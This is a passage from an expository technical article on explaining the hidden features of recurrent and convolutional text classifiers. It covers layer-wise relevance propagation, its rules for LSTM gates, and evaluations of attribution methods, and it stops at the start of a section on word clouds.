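# Describing the hidden features of recurrent text classifiers with their most relevant words, and testing the descriptions by removing features

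## Text classifiers, their hidden features, and three questions about a feature

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one class from a fixed list. It might sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative, or product reviews into music, toys, clothing and office supplies. By 2020 neural networks had become the usual way to build one. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these step by step until the formula mostly gives the right class on texts whose classes people already know.

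A neural text classifier typically reduces a text to a short vector of numbers in its last layers and computes the class from that vector alone. These numbers are the classifier's hidden features. Nobody assigns them a meaning in advance, so to check whether the classifier relies on sensible evidence, we have to work out what each feature responds to. One way is to list the words that contribute most to a feature, ask people which class the list suggests, and compare their answer with the class that the classifier's parameters assign to the feature. Removing the feature and measuring how much performance drops gives a separate check. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) tried this on two kinds of network. In convolutional networks, removing the features that people rated well broadly caused the largest drops, but this pattern held only partly in bidirectional LSTMs, a kind of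 recurrent network.

### The two parts of a classifier

The feature extractor takes a text $x$ and returns the vector $\mathbf{f} = (f_1, \dots, f_d)$. The output layer takes $\mathbf{f}$ and returns a probability for each class:

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b})$$

The output weights $\mathbf{W}$ form a table with one row per class and one column per feature, and $\mathbf{b}$ holds one constant per class. Class $k$ has the score $s_k = W_{k1}f_1 + \dots + W_{kd}f_d + b_k$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

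Nearly all the difficulty is in the extractor. The output layer is simple enough to check by hand, because feature $i$ enters it only through column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}$. With two classes, only the difference between the two weights in that column matters, since adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. For example, a feature with weight 0.209 for positive and 0.385 for negative is evidence for negative whenever its value is above zero, because it raises the negative score more than the positive one.

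### From words to features: the convolutional network

A network computes with numbers, so the first step replaces each word with a vector, its embedding. Embeddings usually come from a separate training run on a huge body of text, which places words with similar uses close together, even when their meanings differ. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good" among vectors trained on 100 billion words of news. After further training on movie reviews, the nearest was "terrible". Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used embeddings of 300 numbers per word and kept them fixed, so the layers above had to learn to tell praise from complaint.

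Kim's paper also set out the convolutional network (CNN) that later work on text took as its standard. Its basic part is a filter: a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ long enough to cover a window of $h$ neighbouring words. The filter slides along the text and gives every window a score,

$$c_i = g(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} + b),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1}$ is the embeddings of the $h$ words laid end to end and $g$ is a simple bending function. A common choice for $g$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Then comes max-pooling. Of all the window scores the network keeps the highest, and that one number is the feature. A text of any length therefore gives exactly as many features as there are filters. A worked example in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has a sentence of 11 tokens, with six numbers for each token. Its filters produce nine rows of scores of different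 lengths, pooling reduces them to nine features, and the output layer turns those into two class scores.

The CNNs in *FIND* had ten filters for each of three window sizes (two, three and four words), so $d = 30$. They took texts of 150 words, with longer ones cut and shorter ones padded. For any one text, a CNN feature is easy to trace to the window that scored highest. The feature would keep its value if every word outside that window changed, as long as no other window scored higher.

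### The LSTM and its two-way version

A recurrent network handles the text one word at a time. It keeps a vector $\mathbf{h}_t$, the hidden state, and computes a new one at each step from the previous state and the current word. In its simplest form it has a well-known training problem. The signal that tells the parameters how to change has to travel back through every step, and over many steps it tends to shrink to nothing or blow up. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector to deal with this, the memory cell $\mathbf{c}_t$. These are the update rules, in the version that Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, give:

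$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{i}_t &= \sigma(V_i \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + U_i \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{a}_i) \\
\mathbf{k}_t &= \sigma(V_k \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + U_k \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{a}_k) \\
\mathbf{o}_t &= \sigma(V_o \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + U_o \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{a}_o) \\
\mathbf{g}_t &= \tanh(V_g \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + U_g \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{a}_g) \\
\mathbf{c}_t &= \mathbf{k}_t \odot \mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \mathbf{i}_t \odot \mathbf{g}_t \\
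\mathbf{h}_t &= \mathbf{o}_t \odot \tanh(\mathbf{c}_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The $V$s, $U$s and $\mathbf{a}$s are parameters, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors position by position. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so $\mathbf{i}$, $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{o}$ act as gates that can be anywhere between closed (0) and open (1). The forget gate $\mathbf{k}$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $\mathbf{i}$ sets how much of the new content $\mathbf{g}$ to add, and the output gate $\mathbf{o}$ sets how much of the memory to pass to the hidden state.

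Suppose a single unit's memory is 0.8 after some praise, and the next word brings new content of −1. With the forget gate at 0.9 and the input gate at 0.5, the memory becomes 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.22. With the output gate at 0.7, the unit's visible value is 0.7 × tanh(0.22), or about 0.15. The addition in the rule for $\mathbf{c}_t$ is important because, as Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, a sum passes the training signal back undiminished, so a memory cell can link words that are far apart until a forget gate closes.

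A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) is two such networks side by side, each with its own parameters. One runs from the first word to the last and the other from the last to the first. There is more than one way to get a single feature vector out of them. Arras and colleagues join the two final hidden states. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues instead gave each direction 15 hidden units and took, for each unit, the highest value it reached at any time step:

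$$f_i = \max_t h_{t,i}$$

This again gives 30 features, so the output layer has the same shape as in their CNN. The extractors are also similar in size, with 37,920 trainable parameters here and 27,030 in the CNN.

BiLSTM features differ from the CNN's features in two ways that matter later. First, a BiLSTM feature lies between −1 and 1 and can be negative, while the CNN's ReLU features cannot. Second, a BiLSTM feature's value cannot be traced to a short window of text. The maximum picks out one position, but the hidden state there depends, through all the gates, on every word the network has processed up to that position. Identifying the words a BiLSTM feature responds to therefore requires a method that divides its value among all the words, and different methods can divide it differently.

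### What drives it, what it counts for, and whether it matters

We can ask three questions about any one feature: what in the text drives its value, which class the model uses it for, and how much the classifier's performance depends on it. What drives the feature depends on the extractor and the texts. For feature $i$, the class is given by column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}$. The effect on performance depends on the whole classifier, including the other 29 features, and on the texts used to measure it. People easily confuse the three questions because one word list can seem to answer them all. For example, if a feature responds to "delicious", they may assume that it counts towards the positive class and improves performance.

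An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a feature in a restaurant review classifier has a value near 0.9 when the review contains "cheap", "quick" or "huge portions", and near 0 otherwise. Most people who saw those words would probably call the feature positive. In the training reviews, though, the words appeared mostly in complaints (such as "cheap cutlery"), and the trained model gives the feature a weight of −0.3 for positive and 0.4 for negative. The model therefore uses it as evidence for negative. When the feature's value is 0.9, it raises the negative score relative to the positive score by 0.9 × (0.4 − (−0.3)) = 0.63.

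In a complaint where the total score for negative is 2.0 higher than for positive, removing the feature reduces the lead to 1.37 and the probability of negative from 0.88 to 0.80, so the label doesn't change. If most reviews have a similar margin because other features also pick up complaints, removing this one will change almost no labels. The people who called the feature positive were right about its words but wrong about how the model uses them, and no one could have used either fact to predict the effect of removal.

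Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found such a feature, with the weights 0.209 and 0.385 given above, in a CNN for restaurant reviews. Some of the people who saw its most typical phrases thought they were positive, but the model counted the feature towards the negative class.

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, found a different distinction, between whether a filter has a class and whether it affects performance. They define a filter's class identity as the class with the largest output weight for it, $\arg\max_k W_{kj}$, so every filter has one, even if its weights are almost equal. They then looked for a threshold for each filter such that, among values above it, the classifier's prediction matched the filter's class at least 75% of the time, and they set all values below the threshold to zero. On short movie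 reviews this discarded about 44% of all feature values, and performance rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, and the classifier still performed well, although that filter had a class identity like any other.

Researchers also divide their methods this way. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, survey work on single neurons, by which they mean any one number that a network component outputs. They note that methods for finding the concept behind a neuron don't by themselves show whether the model's performance depends on that neuron. To test this, they point to ablation, which means changing or zeroing the neuron and observing the effect. Conversely, methods that pick out neurons with a large effect on a prediction don't show what those neurons encode.

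### Reading single units

Researchers were examining hidden units one by one before the LSTM existed. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) traces the practice to Elman, who in 1991 plotted the units of a small recurrent network and matched them to grammatical relations such as agreement. Karpathy and colleagues popularised it by training LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, then colouring the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell started high after each line break and decayed with every character, in effect counting line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks or brackets, or rose with the indentation of the code. One tracked a quotation for some 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100.

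In a blog post of the same year, Karpathy estimated that only about 5% of cells had an interesting and interpretable function like these, while a large portion did nothing readable. He also called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state spreads its information over many units.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, made the same kind of picture for sentiment classifiers, including BiLSTMs. Of the 60 numbers in each sentence vector, a few grew stronger with intensifiers such as "a lot" or "incredibly", and some reversed under negation, though less clearly. Many stayed close to zero, so two sentences of opposite sentiment differed in only a few places. These plots of hand-picked phrases show that readable units exist in such classifiers but give little evidence of how common they are. Hupkes and colleagues (2017),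 in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, found it hard to draw definite conclusions from single cells and thought the approach became less useful as networks grew larger.

*FIND* (Feature Investigation and Disabling) turned this kind of inspection into a repair procedure. People look at a picture of the words behind each feature, and the features they judge irrelevant or harmful are switched off. The paper's three main experiments all use CNNs, and an appendix repeats the first with a BiLSTM. Citing studies by Karpathy and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Jacovi and colleagues, the paper states its premise that each dimension of the final vector "captures patterns or qualities in the input which are useful for classification".

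Much depends on this premise, but the output layer provides no reason for it. If we replace $\mathbf{f}$ with $R\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{W}$ with $\mathbf{W}R^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $R$, every probability stays the same, although each new feature is a blend of the old ones. Any reason to describe single features must therefore come from the extractor. A CNN provides a decent reason, because each feature has its own filter and its own maximum, although Jacovi and colleagues found that one filter often detects several unrelated families of phrases. The reason is weaker for an LSTM. The gates and the maximum act on each unit separately, but at every step the $V$ matrices mix the previous values of all the units in that direction.

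### A running tally instead of separate features

The best evidence against the premise, for sentiment at least, comes from Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They remark that most units in recurrent networks have no clear interpretation, and illustrate this with a tangled plot of every hidden unit of an LSTM over the first 150 tokens of two reviews. The remark is an impression, since they measured the hidden state as a whole and did not count how many units could be interpreted.

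They trained four kinds of recurrent network, including the LSTM, on three sets of reviews and studied the best network of each kind. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden states from 1,000 test reviews. In an untrained network, the states varied along many more directions.

Next they searched for fixed points, states that barely change when no input arrives, so that $\mathbf{h}^* \approx F(\mathbf{h}^*, \mathbf{0})$, where $F$ is the network's update rule. They found about 500, which lie nearly on a single line in the direction of the output weights. This arrangement is called a line attractor. A word like "amazing" moves the state one way along the line, "horrible" moves it the other way, and neutral words hardly move it. The position on the line fades over roughly a thousand tokens, much longer than the average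 Yelp review of about 175 words. They conclude that in nearly all cases the network mainly counts positive and negative words.

The accuracy figures fit this account fairly well. On Yelp the LSTM reached 95.05%, against 93.37% for a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. On the IMDB movie reviews the bag-of-words classifier did better, with 88.53% against the LSTM's 86.93%. Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't think counting explains everything. They suspect that another mechanism handles phrases such as "not bad", but they had not found it. When they replaced the LSTM with its linear approximation over a whole document, accuracy fell sharply because small errors accumulated.

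If a sentiment network works roughly like this, it is odd to describe its units one at a time. Each unit's value would be roughly a fixed multiple of the same running tally, so unit 4 and unit 11 should get the same description, apart from sign and size. Differences between their word lists would come mostly from the small part of each unit's value that the tally doesn't account for.

How far this carries over to the BiLSTMs in *FIND* is uncertain. Those networks learned from 500 Yelp reviews rather than 500,000, and they keep each unit's maximum instead of its final value. If the units keep running tallies, a unit that rises with praise would record the most favourable point in the review, and a unit that rises with complaints would record the least favourable one, so the 30 features might be many copies of only two kinds. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not look for a line attractor,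 so this is a guess. Their other task, sorting product reviews into four categories, would probably need more than one dimension.

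## Relevance: dividing a feature's value among the words

A relevance score is the part of a feature's value on one text that a method assigns to one word. The score is positive if the word raised the value and negative if the word lowered it. The scores of all the words in the text should add up to the feature's value.

A plain sum is easy to divide among its terms. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) starts with the example of a woman who works $x$ hours at one job at a rate of $p$ and $y$ hours at another at a rate of $q$. Her income is $px + qy$, so $px$ comes from the first job and $qy$ from the second. A neural network contains many sums like this, but it also passes numbers through nonlinear functions and multiplies them together, and then the division is no longer obvious. For example, if a room is 4 metres by 5, there is no clear way to say how many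 of its 20 square metres come from the length.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015 for image classifiers, starts from the number to be explained and works back through the network. At each operation, a fixed rule divides the relevance of the result among the inputs.

### Weighted sums

Take a unit $k$ whose value is $x_k = g(z_k)$, where $z_k = \sum_j x_j w_{jk} + b_k$. Each input $j$ contributes $x_j w_{jk}$ to the sum. If the relevance $R_k$ has arrived at unit $k$, the epsilon rule sends input $j$ its proportional part:

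$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_k)} \, R_k$$

If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. The activation function $g$ doesn't affect the split, because LRP passes the relevance of its output unchanged to its input. Suppose two inputs contribute 0.8 and −0.3, the bias is zero, and $g$ is tanh. The sum is 0.5, so the unit's value is tanh(0.5), or about 0.46. If the unit's relevance is also 0.46, the inputs receive 0.74 and −0.28.

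These parts add up to 0.46 again. This property is called conservation. If every step has it, the scores of the words add up to the number that LRP started from. In practice, some relevance is lost to the small constant $\epsilon$, which limits the size of the fraction when contributions almost cancel. With contributions of 1.01 and −1.00 and a relevance of 0.2 to divide, the parts would be 20.2 and −20 without $\epsilon$. An $\epsilon$ of 0.001 shrinks them a little and absorbs about a tenth of the 0.2.

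Relevance can also be lost through the bias. By default, Arras and colleagues assign the bias a share of the relevance, which never reaches a word. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe a version that splits this share equally among the inputs, so all the relevance reaches the words, including the part that no word caused. In both versions, the pass ends at the embeddings, and a word's score is the sum of the relevance assigned to each number in its embedding.

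Conservation is a weak requirement. A method that gave the whole value to the first word of every text would satisfy it perfectly.

### Starting at a feature instead of a class

LRP normally explains a prediction by starting at the score of one class, $s_k$, and ignoring the other classes. To explain a feature, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues started one layer earlier, with $R = f_i$ at feature $i$ and zero at the other 29 features. The output weights therefore do not affect the words' relevance scores.

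There is a simple relation between the two kinds of score. Every rule multiplies the arriving relevance by a ratio that the text and the network have already fixed, so doubling the starting amount doubles every word's score. A pass from class $k$ would deliver $W_{ki} f_i$ to feature $i$. If we leave $\epsilon$ aside and write $r_i(w)$ for the relevance of word $w$ to feature $i$, the relevance of the word to the class is therefore

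$$R_k(w) = \sum_i W_{ki}\, r_i(w).$$

A word's relevance to a prediction is thus a weighted sum of its relevance to each feature. The published tests check only this sum.

In a CNN, LRP is almost unnecessary when it starts at a feature, because all the relevance goes to the one window that max-pooling kept. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that extracting the words with non-zero scores gives the same phrases as taking those windows directly. Dividing a feature's relevance among the words is harder in a BiLSTM, mostly because of the gates.

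### Gates

Each product in the LSTM's update rules has a gate $g$ and a signal $s$, which is the old memory, the new content or the bent memory. For $p = g \cdot s$, Arras and colleagues proposed in 2017 to give the signal everything:

$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_p$$

The gate still affects relevance under this rule, because it helps set the size of the product in the forward pass. If the gate was nearly closed, the product is small and receives little of the relevance divided at the next sum.

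Other researchers have split the relevance equally between the gate $g$ and the signal $s$, or in proportion to their values, which gives the gate $g/(g+s)$ of it. The proportional rule is odd because it adds two numbers that the network multiplied. It divides by zero when, for example, the gate is 0.5 and the signal is −0.5.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give a mathematical argument for the signal-takes-all rule. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the gate and the signal before their bending functions. Near the observed point, they model the relevance of the product as

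$$\hat{R}(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,c,$$

with the constant $c$ chosen to fit the actual relevance. They then look for the nearest point where this function is zero and ask how much each input's distance from that point accounts for. Since $\sigma$ is never zero, the signal has to be, and the nearest such point is $(z_g, 0)$: the same gate with no signal. The first-order terms of a Taylor expansion around it are

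$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gate:} \quad & \sigma'(z_g)\,\tanh(0)\,c\,(z_g - z_g) = 0 \\
\text{signal:} \quad & \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh'(0)\,c\,(z_s - 0) = \sigma(z_g)\,c\,z_s
\end{aligned}$$

So the gate receives no relevance. The signal's term isn't quite right either, because it contains $z_s$ where the function contains $\tanh(z_s)$. At $z_s = 0.3$ the difference is about 3%, but at $z_s = 2$ the term is more than twice the amount to be divided, since $\tanh(2)$ is 0.96. The rule removes this difference by giving the signal all of $R_p$. If the network used the identity function instead of tanh, the two would match exactly.

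The strength of this argument depends on the reference point. The argument compares what happened with a case where the signal was absent and the gate was unchanged. That comparison is sensible if gates only regulate the flow of the signal. But if a word's main effect was to open or close a gate, we would want to compare with a different gate setting, which an expansion around $(z_g, 0)$ leaves out.

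### Three words in one memory cell

A small invented cell shows what the rule does. Three words add 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5 to the memory (these numbers already include the input gate). The forget gate is 0.9 at word two and 0.5 at word three. To keep things simple, what a word adds depends only on that word. Then:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_1 &= 0.6 \\
c_2 &= 0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.34 \\
c_3 &= 0.5 \times 0.34 + 0.5 = 0.67
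\end{aligned}$$

The division works backwards from 0.67, starting with the last sum, where word three's addition gets 0.50 and the old memory gets 0.17. The forget gate gets none of the 0.17, so all of it goes to $c_2$, which was the sum of 0.54 from word one and −0.20 from word two. Half of each is left, so word one receives 0.27 and word two receives −0.10. Together with word three's 0.50, these shares add up to 0.67.

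Word three also halved the memory of everything before it, which its share of 0.50 doesn't reflect. Without word three, the memory would have stayed at 0.34, so the word raised it by 0.33. The difference of 0.17 is what it erased. Word two also erased a little of word one, and by the same comparison its effect is −0.13 instead of −0.10.

These differences, found by removing one word at a time, are 0.27, −0.13 and 0.33. They include the effect of erasing, but they add up to 0.47, so they don't divide the value of 0.67 among the words. LRP divides everything in the memory among the words, but it doesn't show which words erased what. Both methods are valid, but an LRP score of 0.50 doesn't mean that the value would be 0.50 lower without that word.

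The step from memory to feature only rescales the words' shares. With an output gate of 0.8, the unit's value is 0.8 × tanh(0.67), or about 0.47, so the shares shrink to 0.19, −0.07 and 0.35. Word three's share includes nothing for its part in setting the output gate.

### Early words and the maximum over time

In general, the share of word $t$ in the memory at step $T$ is what it added, multiplied by every forget gate since:

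$$\Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} k_s\Big)\, i_t\, g_t$$

With forget gates at 0.9, 35% of a word's addition remains after ten steps, 12% after twenty and about half a percent after fifty. Unless the gates stay very close to 1, only the last few words before step $T$ get much relevance. In this simplified cell, the low relevance of earlier words is accurate, because their additions have faded from the memory to the same degree.

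In a real LSTM, relevance can also reach earlier words by a second route. The previous hidden state helps to produce the new content, so part of the relevance of word three's addition belongs to earlier words. Suppose the previous state supplied a quarter of the sum behind that addition. Then word three keeps 0.375 of its 0.50, and the other 0.125 goes back through the earlier memory to words one and two in the ratio of 0.54 to −0.20. The shares become 0.47, −0.17 and 0.375. They still add up to 0.67 (apart from rounding), but word one now has the largest share. The previous state also includes the other units of the same direction, so the relevance of one feature travels through their memories too.

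*FIND* takes each unit's maximum over time, which limits the words that can receive relevance. If this works as max-pooling does in a CNN, all the relevance goes to the step where the unit peaked, so only words the unit had processed by then can receive any. If a forward unit peaks at word 12 of a 150-word review, the 138 words after it get exactly zero. A backward unit starts from the end of the review, so only the words from its peak to the end can receive relevance.

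Suppose the memory is the unit's value, and word three in the small cell had added 0.2 instead of 0.5. The memory would have gone from 0.6 to 0.34 to 0.37, so its maximum would be at word one, which would get the whole 0.6. Word two lowered the memory but would get no negative score, because the network hadn't read it by that step. With the final state instead of the maximum, word two would still get −0.10. Using the maximum therefore reduces negative scores, because it leaves out words that lower a unit's value after its peak. Words that lowered the value before the peak can still get negative scores, and a unit whose highest value is below zero must have a negative total.

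### Tests on arithmetic

We rarely know the correct division for a real text. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, therefore built a task where it is known. An LSTM reads a sequence of random numbers, two of which are marked by a special position in the input, and must add those two or subtract the second from the first. The correct relevance of each of the two is its own value (negated for the second number in subtraction), and every other step should get zero.

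They trained 50 LSTMs with a single memory cell for each task, and all of them solved it almost perfectly. Training sequences had 4 to 10 steps and test sequences had 13 or 14. The table gives the average correlation between relevance and the actual number and, for subtraction, the share of total absolute relevance that went to the two numbers.

| Method | Addition, first / second number | Subtraction, first / second number | Share on the two numbers (subtraction) |
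|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.985 / −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.990 / −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.000 / 1.000 | −0.259 / −0.500 | 49.4% |
| LRP, half to the gate | 0.290 / 0.515 | 0.077 / −0.289 | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.008 / 0.101 | 0.031 / −0.084 | 15.0% |

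Gradient times input multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. Occlusion sets one input to zero and records how much the output changes. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues designed for LSTMs, runs the network forward while tracking two contributions separately, one from the chosen words and one from everything else.

Four of the methods get addition right, but two of those four fail at subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters. Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion fails because the network was never trained on a sequence with only one number in it, and that contextual decomposition fails because its straight-line approximation of the gates is poor when they are almost fully open or closed. The gate rule also makes a large difference, since the two LRP variants that give relevance to the gates fail even at addition, although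 they too are designed to conserve relevance.

Because these networks have one cell and an output layer without a bias, their prediction is a fixed multiple of the single hidden unit. The arithmetic test is therefore also a test of relevance for a feature, though only in a network with a single feature.

### Tests on film reviews

The second test used real sentences and the BiLSTM of Li and colleagues, which has 60 hidden units per direction. The network sorts film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and classifies 46.3% of full sentences correctly. Arras and colleagues took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, computed each word's relevance to the true class, and deleted up to three words per sentence. In sentences the network had classified correctly, they deleted the most relevant words first and expected accuracy to fall. In sentences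 it had misclassified, they deleted the least relevant words first and expected accuracy to rise, because those words should be evidence against the true class.

The scores are on a scale where 0 is the effect of deleting words at random and 100 is the effect of deleting them in the order given by occlusion, measured in probabilities. Signal-takes-all LRP scored 97 on the sentences the network had classified correctly and 49 on the others. Contextual decomposition scored 92 and 36, and gradient times input scored 66 and 31. The proportional rule scored 15 and 11, and the half-and-half rule was about the same as random deletion, at −3 and 3.

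Occlusion chooses words by how much the probability drops when each one is removed. This is almost the same as the test, so occlusion has an advantage, and a score of 100 does not mean a perfect explanation. LRP nearly matches occlusion on the first group, which is a good result because LRP needs only one backward pass, while occlusion needs a separate run for every word. LRP's score of 49 on the second group is less impressive, though a version of occlusion that uses raw scores instead of probabilities scored only 50.

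A different task provides some support. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (Poerner, Schütze and Roth, 2018) tests whether explanations identify the noun that makes a verb singular or plural. LRP was one of the two best methods on this task, and both used the signal-takes-all rule.

*FIND* needed the relevance of words to one feature among 30, which none of this tests. The deletion test checks only the weighted sum $\sum_i W_{ki} r_i(w)$. Suppose LRP gives "delicious" 0.2 too much for one feature and 0.2 too little for another, and both features have the same weights. The errors cancel, so the class-level score is correct even though the word lists of both features are wrong. This could easily happen when units exchange information at every step, as they do in an LSTM. The network in the deletion test also joined its final hidden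 states, so LRP was not tested on the maximum over time.

A simple, direct test of the relevance scores would be to delete the words with the highest relevance to feature $i$, run the network again, and see whether $f_i$ falls by more than it does after random deletions. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues adapted the 2017 code of Arras and colleagues for their BiLSTMs but do not report running this test on them.

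### When gates carry information

In their 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues report that the signal-takes-all rule's arithmetic results get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, but they don't give a figure for the decline. They suggest this happens because a larger network may also use its gates to store the input numbers.

An input gate could store a number in a cell's memory by opening wider for larger numbers while the cell's new content stays at 1 because of its bias. The rule would then send the relevance to the constant content and from there to the bias, where it stops, even though the information came in through the gate. A network with one cell has little capacity to store numbers this way. The BiLSTMs in *FIND* had 15 cells in each direction, so we can't assume that the near-perfect correlations in the table hold for them.

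The same chapter includes a case where signal-takes-all fails. An agent moves along a line and collects coins, but coins count only after it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the final reward from the record of the game. It stored the moneybag pickup in memory and used it to open the input gate for coins. Signal-takes-all gave all the relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag. The half-and-half and proportional rules, which did badly on arithmetic and film reviews, both assigned relevance to the moneybag, though they lost a small amount of relevance in the process.

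*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced this way of redistributing rewards, had already warned of inconsistencies when gates are in use but receive no relevance. The right rule for products therefore depends on whether the trained network uses its gates to control the flow of content or to carry content, and people who apply LRP to a trained classifier usually don't know which.

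One response is to change the network. The chapter describes an LSTM built so that LRP has less to go wrong:

- The forget gate is always 1, so early words don't fade and no word can erase another.
- New content is always positive, so contributions to a cell never cancel. Negative biases stop the memory from simply growing with the length of the text.
- New content depends only on the current input, and the input and output gates depend only on the previous outputs of the cells. The current word can therefore enter the memory by one route only.

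In the three-word cell, the first change alone would make the shares 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5, exactly what the words added. The second change would rule out negative shares like the −0.2, so evidence against a feature would need a separate cell. A stricter version also drops the output gate, and the strictest has no gates.

The restrictions don't remove the problem completely. The moneybag network had no forget or output gates, but its one remaining gate was enough to hide the moneybag. Arras and colleagues also expect that a restricted network may need more memory cells to solve the same problems. And the restrictions don't help someone who wants to explain an existing standard BiLSTM.

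### Relevance in newer recurrent models

The choice between these rules came up again with state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks. The best known is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. Its core resembles an LSTM's memory without the bending functions:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = A_t \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + B_t \mathbf{x}_t, \qquad \mathbf{y}_t = C_t \mathbf{h}_t$$

The network computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input, so they act roughly like forget, input and output gates. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) showed in *MambaLRP* that plain gradient times input breaks conservation here, because it also counts the words' effect on $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$. They fix this by treating all three as constants during the backward pass, which is the same idea as signal-takes-all.

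Each Mamba block also multiplies the output of this recurrence by a gate, a second quantity computed from the input. For this product they chose a different rule, assigning half the relevance to each factor. They compared the options by deleting words from film-review sentences in order of relevance and measuring the area between the curves for deleting the least and the most relevant words first, where a larger area is better. The equal split scored 1.978, against 1.577 for assigning no relevance to the gate. On images the scores were 4.715 and 3.592. Treating $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants mattered most, since the film-review score fell to 0.577 without it.

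This is the reverse of the LSTM result, where half-and-half was no better than chance. A likely reason is that Mamba's second factor can be negative or much larger than 1, so it acts more like a second signal than a valve.

MambaLRP had mixed results in later comparisons. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) trained Mamba models to copy a sequence, a task where the correct source of every output token is known. They scored each method on how well it ranked the true source, with 1 being perfect. MambaLRP scored 0.40, and the best version of their own method scored 0.88. Their method expresses each output as a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. Both methods hold the gates fixed at their actual values, so the difference can't come from giving gates more credit.

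*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP's maps for an image version of Mamba with records of where people looked. The maps could cover nearly the same regions as the gaze while their intensities had almost no linear correlation with it. This comparison measures whether a model relies on the regions people look at. It can't show whether LRP divided the relevance correctly, because a correct map would also score badly if the model relied on regions people rarely look at.

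Some applications of LRP to LSTMs ignore the gates. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), a paper on predicting how long equipment will last, skips the inside of the LSTM and divides the relevance according to the absolute size of the input weights. This is easy to compute, but the proportions are the same for every input, so in a text classifier the rule couldn't distinguish "delicious" from "disgusting".

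Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) still use the signal-takes-all rule in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*, where they apply it to the products in gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Their networks keep a memory for each person in a simulated epidemic and update it after each meeting. When they followed relevance through the memory updates, the 20 most relevant meetings in an example case included the whole chain of infection. Methods that used only the final layers found at best the last few steps of the chain.

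Their framework treats relevance as flowing along paths and can add up the relevance along all the paths through any chosen set of units. They work through the LSTM as an example, cell by cell. In a BiLSTM text classifier, the same method could show how much of a feature's value came through its own memory and how much through the memories of other units. A list of word scores leaves out this information.

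## The word summary: what a list of top words keeps and loses

With 500 training reviews and 30 features, LRP gives 15,000 sets of word scores, one for each feature on each review. That is too many to read, so a word summary keeps only the words with the most extreme scores for each feature. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues drew their summaries as word clouds, which print the most prominent words in the largest type.

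### Building the clouds

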